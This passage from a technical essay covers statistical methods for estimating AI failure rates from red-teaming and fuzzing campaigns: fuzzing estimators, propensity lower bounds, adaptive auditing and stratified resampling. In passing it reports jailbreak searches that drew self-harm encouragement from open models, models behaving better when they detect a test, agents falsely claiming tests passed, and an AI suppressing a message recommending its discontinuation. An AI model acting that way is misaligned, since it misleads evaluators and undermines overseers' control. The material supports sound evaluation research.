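Later that year, Böhme (2018) pointed out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that ecologists already correct for adaptive searching, for example by using the Horvitz-Thompson correction with adaptive cluster sampling. Böhme called for similar corrections in software testing and suggested using adaptive cluster sampling to study rare program behaviours that cluster in small regions of the input space.

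This was a research proposal and did not include an estimator for fuzzers. The obstacles are much the same as for rewritten prompts. A fuzzer's random alterations don't form symmetric neighbourhoods, and its starting inputs are not a random sample from a list.

Böhme also noted that testers have an advantage over ecologists, because they can check a forecast within the same campaign. A tester can predict how many new behaviours will appear in the next hour, count them, and use the difference to adjust later forecasts. Red teams could do this without running extra tests.

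### Estimators for a changing search

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, gave the first probabilistic analysis of adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level. One likely reason for the underestimate is that altered copies of a new seed often repeat its behaviour, so that behaviour no longer counts as seen only once.

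*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) summarises the theory behind this work. It measures how far the distribution of behaviours shifts during a campaign and shows that the bias shrinks with time under realistic assumptions. In experiments with another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, the chance of a new discovery fell roughly as a power of the number of inputs. For most programs, a line fitted to the first 10,000 inputs of a billion-input campaign explained over 97% of the later variation on a logarithmic scale.

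Böhme and colleagues introduced two classes of estimator, both of which use the fact that the fuzzer's probabilities change only when it adds a seed:

- **Reset** counts the behaviours seen exactly once since a recent seed was added, ignoring everything before that.
- **Mean Local** keeps a separate count for each seed. It calculates f₁/n from the inputs made by altering that seed, then averages the results, weighted by the fuzzer's chance of choosing each seed next.

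Mean Local would suit a red-teaming loop that records each test's parent prompt. Its weakness is how it treats parents that the loop hasn't used yet. Suppose a loop has three parents and chooses among them at random. The first has produced 1,000 tests, in which two kinds of failure each appeared exactly once, so its estimate is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The second has produced 500 tests, in which no kind of failure appeared exactly once, so the method uses 1/(500 + 2) instead, which is also about 0.2%. The third is new and gets a default value of 100%. The average is 33%, and nearly all of it comes from the default.

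In their experiments, Böhme and colleagues found that Mean Local performed best and that Reset was sometimes too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both again and identified another problem, which also affects blackbox fuzzing. They count small blocks of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach many new blocks at once. In their example, four blocks have been seen exactly once after 99 inputs (f₁ = 4). Input 100 enters a new part of the program and raises f₁ to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

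Their solution is to count the inputs that reached at least one such block, instead of the blocks themselves. In the illustration, this gives 3/100, or 3%. In 24-hour blackbox campaigns on eight programs, the new estimate typically had about a fifth of the error of f₁/n. On the database program SQLite, the actual chance of a discovery fell below one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes, while f₁/n took nearly six hours.

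Greybox campaigns on the same eight programs were much harder to estimate. The table compares each estimate with the rate of discovery that the researchers observed, averaging on a logarithmic scale:

| Estimator | Average error | Range across programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 to 200,000 times too low |
| Mean Local | 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean Local with the new count | 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

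Part of Reset's error may come from its denominator, since the formula, as Lee and Böhme write it, divides the recent count by all the inputs in the campaign. Mean Local overestimates, which is safer than underestimating, but an estimate 33 times too high could keep a team testing long after it should have stopped.

Forecasts of the discovery rate have been more successful. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2024) shuffled the order of results within short stretches of a campaign to imitate a search whose probabilities don't change. They estimated the rate for each shuffled stretch, fitted a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales and extended it to forecast later rates. They tested this on 30 week-long campaigns for each of five programs. On four of the programs, the forecasts were about ten times closer to the observed rate than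 those of a standard ecological method, which were usually too low. Their method was also significantly better at predicting when the rate would fall below a chosen threshold on three of the five programs.

Estimates of the total that a fuzzer can reach are harder to check, because the true total is usually unknown. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) examines a recent hypothesis that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of behaviours seen once equals the number seen twice. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, 447 paths had been seen once and 70 twice after 12 hours, and the estimated total was about 6,400. After 24 hours the counts were 95 and 42, and the estimated total was about 5,200, which is fewer paths than AFL eventually found.

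### What counts as a kind of AI failure

Unlike a program's paths, kinds of AI failure have no exact definition, and the estimate depends heavily on how the tester defines them. With 1,000 random draws from the pool of prompts, f₁/n averages 0.12% if each group counts as one kind, 0.20% if every failing prompt is its own kind, and 0.03% if all failures are the same kind. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question, so the tester should choose the definition before looking at the results.

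Someone also has to decide which failures are duplicates, and mistakes can change f₁ a lot. Suppose 1,000 random tests produce 40 failures, 20 of each of two kinds. No kind has been seen exactly once, so the estimate should be zero. If a language model sorting these failures wrongly labels four as unique, the estimate rises to 0.4%. Wrongly merging two different failures lowers the estimate and can hide a new kind. People also find such judgments hard. Böhme cites a study in which experts judged whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only 60% of the time.

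A judge's false alarms can distort the estimate even more. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, 1,000 tests will produce about ten false failures. If each looks different from the rest, they add about one percentage point to the estimate.

A single conversation may also contain several new kinds of failure. For example, a long agent run may go wrong in five new ways. Lee and Böhme handle this by counting such a run once.

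Random variation in a model's replies is not a problem by itself, because the chance of each kind of failure can stay the same from test to test. But if an agent retains information from earlier tests or changes files that later tests use, the tests are no longer independent. For software, Böhme recommends restoring the whole system to the same state before each test.

Even with all this settled, the estimate applies only to the search that produced the tests. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, and no estimate based on its results includes that risk. Similarly, a red-teaming loop that writes only short, single-turn prompts may have almost no chance of finding anything new, while users keep discovering failures in long conversations.

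The estimate describes what users will encounter only if the tests are random draws from their traffic. For a red-teaming loop, it is better read as the chance that an attacker with a similar tool, and no more resources than the tester, finds something the tester missed. Böhme suggests this reading for security testing.

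## What can be claimed when selection probabilities are unknown

Active testing corrects for an adaptive search because the tester records the probability of each choice. Most red teaming produces only a list of failures and perhaps a log of the attempts, without those probabilities.

Weighting that log cannot recover the prevalence, because systems with very different failure rates can produce the same log. Suppose the prevalence is 0.2% in the pool of 100,000 prompts, and a red-teamer who suspects one topic finds one group of 50 failures and stops. If another 5,000 prompts also failed, all on a topic the red-teamer never thought to try, the prevalence would be 5.2%, but the red-teamer would do the same things and write the same log. A formula that uses only the log gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

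### What a free search establishes

A confirmed failure shows that the system can fail. Kaur calculates that if a search procedure has a 1% chance of producing a false finding, a reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce that output.

Yang and colleagues point out that a single observed failure doesn't show how often the failure happens, even on the same prompt. The tester can measure the rate on that prompt by running it another 100 times and leaving the original run out of the count.

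If the failures come from a known pool, the list also gives a lower bound on prevalence. Fifty distinct failures in a pool of 100,000 prompts mean that at least 0.05% of the pool fails, however the red-teamer found them. Likewise, 300 real failures in a log of a million conversations mean that at least 0.03% of those conversations failed. The true rate may be far higher. Prompts that the red-teamer invented give no such bound, because nobody knows how often users send them.

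### Lower bounds on rare replies

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a different kind of lower bound in 2025. Its propensity bound, or PRBO, concerns how often a model gives a certain kind of reply to a given prompt. A second model, the proposal, writes replies that show the behaviour more often than the target's do. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the score for each sampled reply y to prompt x as

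λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where p and q are the probabilities that the target and the proposal would write that reply, S measures how well the reply fits a description of the behaviour, and λ sets how much S counts.

The last two terms are the logarithm of an importance weight. The average score is a lower bound because the average of the logarithms of some numbers is never more than the logarithm of their average. In the simplest case, the proposal produces only replies that fully show the behaviour, and S is 0 for all of them. The average score is then at most the logarithm of the target's probability of showing the behaviour.

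For example, suppose the target can misbehave on a prompt in only two ways, with reply A (probability 0.1%) or reply B (0.01%), for a total of 0.11%. If a proposal writes each reply half the time, dividing the target's probabilities by the proposal's gives weights of 0.2% and 0.02%. Their ordinary average is 0.11%, which is exact. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.063%, which is too low but valid as a lower bound. If the proposal wrote A ten times as often as B, both weights would be 0.11% and the bound would be exact. *Priced Guidance* (2026), which concerns language models that generate research ideas, proves the general version for guided runs that always succeed. The bound is exact only if the guided runs have the same distribution as the unguided runs that succeed.

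If the proposal never produces some kinds of bad reply, the bound falls but remains valid. The average score over a limited number of sampled replies also has sampling error, so the tester needs a confidence limit on it.

Transluce used the bound to guide a search, training agents by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that draw out a described behaviour. The score is useful before the target has misbehaved, because it rises as the proposal's bad replies become more likely under the target. According to 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab, *3b1b Talent*, the agents searched open-weight models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

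These bounds apply to the prompts that the agents wrote. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann says that Transluce's search techniques don't show how likely the situations they find are to occur in real use. To find that out, Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where it is available, and describes work on realistic simulated users.

### Testing for a weak subgroup during the search

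A tester can make stronger claims by drawing at random from parts of the reference distribution, even if the tester chooses those parts freely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops tests for audits in which the auditor decides what to test next, and when to stop, as results come in.

The audit tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that every sufficiently common subgroup of inputs has a pass rate at or above a threshold. The second is that, by test m at the latest, every subgroup the auditor chooses will have a pass rate below that threshold. Rejecting the first means that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

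To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor keeps a running product of likelihood ratios. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroups pass only 60% of the time. A failure has probability 0.4 under the bet and 0.1 at the threshold, so it multiplies the evidence by 4. A pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. The evidence starts at 1, and the auditor rejects the model's hypothesis if it reaches 20. Three failures and one pass give

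4 × 4 × 4 × 2/3 ≈ 43

which is enough. Three failures and three passes give 19, which is not.

The auditor can check the product after every test and stop at any time. If a subgroup passes 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, and it is lower for subgroups that pass more often. So if the model's hypothesis is true, the product can't grow on average, whichever subgroups the auditor picks. If the product had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, an auditor who stopped there would end with an average above the starting value of 1, which is impossible. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%. With an ordinary p-value, an auditor who keeps checking will eventually get a significant result by chance.

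The fixed bet of 60% is poor at detecting milder problems. For example, a subgroup that passes 80% of the time is below the threshold, but the evidence against it tends to shrink. One of Zhou and colleagues' variants replaces the fixed bet with an estimate based on the results so far. Another splits the initial stake among many possible starting points, which helps when the auditor takes time to find the weak subgroup. After 20 passes, the simple product needs nine failures in a row to reach 20. If the stake is instead spread evenly over starting points at each of the first 50 tests, five failures in a row are enough.

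The auditor's hypothesis takes longer to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test of it can do better than chance before test m, because the auditor might still find a failure mode in time. From test m onwards, the auditor keeps a second product that grows with passes. With a bet of 99%, each pass multiplies this product by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1, so 32 passes in a row are enough to reject the hypothesis. Strictly, a rejection shows only that the auditor did not settle entirely on subgroups below the threshold.

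### What the tests still require

The auditor must draw each test at random from the reference distribution within the chosen subgroup, but doesn't have to explain or record how they chose that subgroup. Suppose a topic passes 95% of the time. Three random draws from it will all fail about once in 8,000 tries, but an expert who hand-picks the hardest prompts might get three failures immediately. The evidence would then reach 64 even though the topic's pass rate is above the threshold. Rewriting a prompt that has just failed also breaks the rule, because the new prompt isn't a random draw.

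If the auditor has to generate the test cases, Zhou and colleagues advise describing the result as a finding about the generator's distribution. A subgroup that is common among generated prompts may fall below the minimum subgroup size among real prompts.

That minimum size also determines which problems count as failure modes. With a threshold of 0.9, more than 10% of a subgroup has to fail. The pool of 100,000 prompts has only 200 failures, so a subgroup can reach that failure rate only if it has fewer than 2,000 prompts, or 2% of the pool. With the 5% minimum that Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments, the pool therefore has no failure modes.

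### Strong and weak auditors

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's results on 448 graduate-level science questions, with a threshold of 0.85. In some versions the model was weak at chemistry, and in one it had no weak subject. An adaptive auditor predicted where the model would fail using a set of small neural networks, which it retrained after every result. It detected the weakness much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. It did best using the variant that combines updated bets with many starting points. An auditor given the weak subgroup in advance needed only about 15 to 25 tests.

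No method reported a failure mode in the model that had none, which supports the theory. But that model had a pass rate of at least 0.85 on every type of question, so even an auditor that hand-picked the hardest questions would have raised few false alarms. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an auditor breaks the random-draw rule.

The paper also reports an audit of a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and eleven categories were below the threshold of 0.83. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories but still concentrated its sampling on the weak ones. The same variant again worked best, except when compared with an auditor that was given the weak categories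 in advance.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a real failure mode. Zhou and colleagues say these passes are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but people could mistake them for evidence of robustness. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

Kaur suggests measuring an auditor's strength by running the same campaign on a reference model known to have the problem. Suppose a campaign finds failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead found failures in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would reduce those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better when it detects a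 test.

### Turning found clusters into strata

To estimate prevalence after a free search, the tester can use the search only to divide up the reference distribution, then measure each part with new random samples:

1. Write a rule that decides from the prompt alone whether it belongs to the region where the search found failures, and then freeze the rule.
2. Apply the rule to a large random sample of traffic to measure the region's share. This requires no graded replies.
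3. Test fresh random draws from inside the region.
4. Test a separate random sample from outside it.

The prevalence is the region's share times the failure rate inside it, plus the remaining share times the failure rate outside it. With several regions, the tester can assign each prompt to the first rule it matches, so that no prompt counts twice.

The rule doesn't have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased, as long as the tester uses the same rule throughout. If the rule misses some related failures, they belong to the outside part, and the outside sample can pick them up. If it includes harmless prompts, the failure rate inside is lower.

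Suppose the region has 0.1% of traffic and half of its prompts fail. The results might look like this, with standard errors after the ± signs:

| Quantity | Data | Estimate | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region's share of traffic | 1,000 of 1 million messages match the rule | 0.100% ± 0.003 points | |
| Failure rate inside | 100 failures in 200 tests | 50% ± 3.5 points | 0.050% ± 0.004 points |
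| Failure rate outside | No failures in 3,000 tests | At most 0.1% (95% limit) | At most 0.1% |

The upper limit on the failure rate comes from the chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, 3,000 random draws would contain none only 5% of the time. A sample with no failures can still come from a model that sometimes fails. Reichherzer and colleagues give the example of a model tested before and after fine-tuning meant to make a coding failure rarer. Two thousand replies from each version typically contain no failures, so the tester can't tell whether the fine-tuning helped.

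Adding the two 95% upper limits would overstate the confidence, because either could be wrong. The 97.5% limits are 0.058% inside the region and 0.123% outside, so the prevalence is at most about 0.18% with 95% confidence. Failures inside the region alone put it above about 0.04%. More tests inside would hardly narrow this range. Testing 30,000 draws from outside the region instead of 3,000, again without a failure, would lower the upper limit to about 0.07%.

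Suppose the rule covers a region containing one group of failures and its border, which is 110 of the 100,000 prompts in the pool. The tester can test all 110. The other 150 failures are outside the region, and 3,000 random draws there have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The estimate of the failure rate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 0.08 of a simple random sample of the same size, because three quarters of the failures are outside the region.

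### Why the original failures can't be reused

The tester can't use the failures that led them to a region to estimate its failure rate, because they chose the region for containing those failures. In the extreme case, a region defined by listing only the failing prompts has a failure rate of 100% on the data used to choose it.

The bias also affects ordinary topics. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of 100 topics, and a tester runs 20 tests on each. The worst topic will show about four failures on average, or 20%, by chance. Fresh tests on that topic would fail about 5% of the time. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. For the same reason, failures from the outside sample count towards the outside rate, but if the tester turns them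 into a new region, that region needs fresh tests.

Separating the data from the start avoids the problem. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that builds benchmarks from about 250,000 real sessions with AI agents. Its developers set aside 20,000 sessions to discover bad behaviours, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, and wrote rules to locate each behaviour. They used the other sessions to build the benchmarks. A tester who wanted failure rates could randomly sample those other sessions.

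Circular analysis can also distort conclusions about why a model fails. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied actions that people would disapprove of, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. Their first test scenarios usually produced no such behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. They warn that if researchers revise only a scenario in which the model is under threat, removing the threat will probably reduce the bad behaviour, even if the threat itself doesn't influence the model. This happens because the researchers tuned every other detail to the version with the threat.

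To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tried each revision on random combinations of 12 factors, including the threat, and on randomly chosen models. They then used about 629,000 samples from 23 models to compare how much each factor changed the behaviour. They think this protects the comparisons between factors, but they don't know how well the results apply to more natural settings, because they still designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour.
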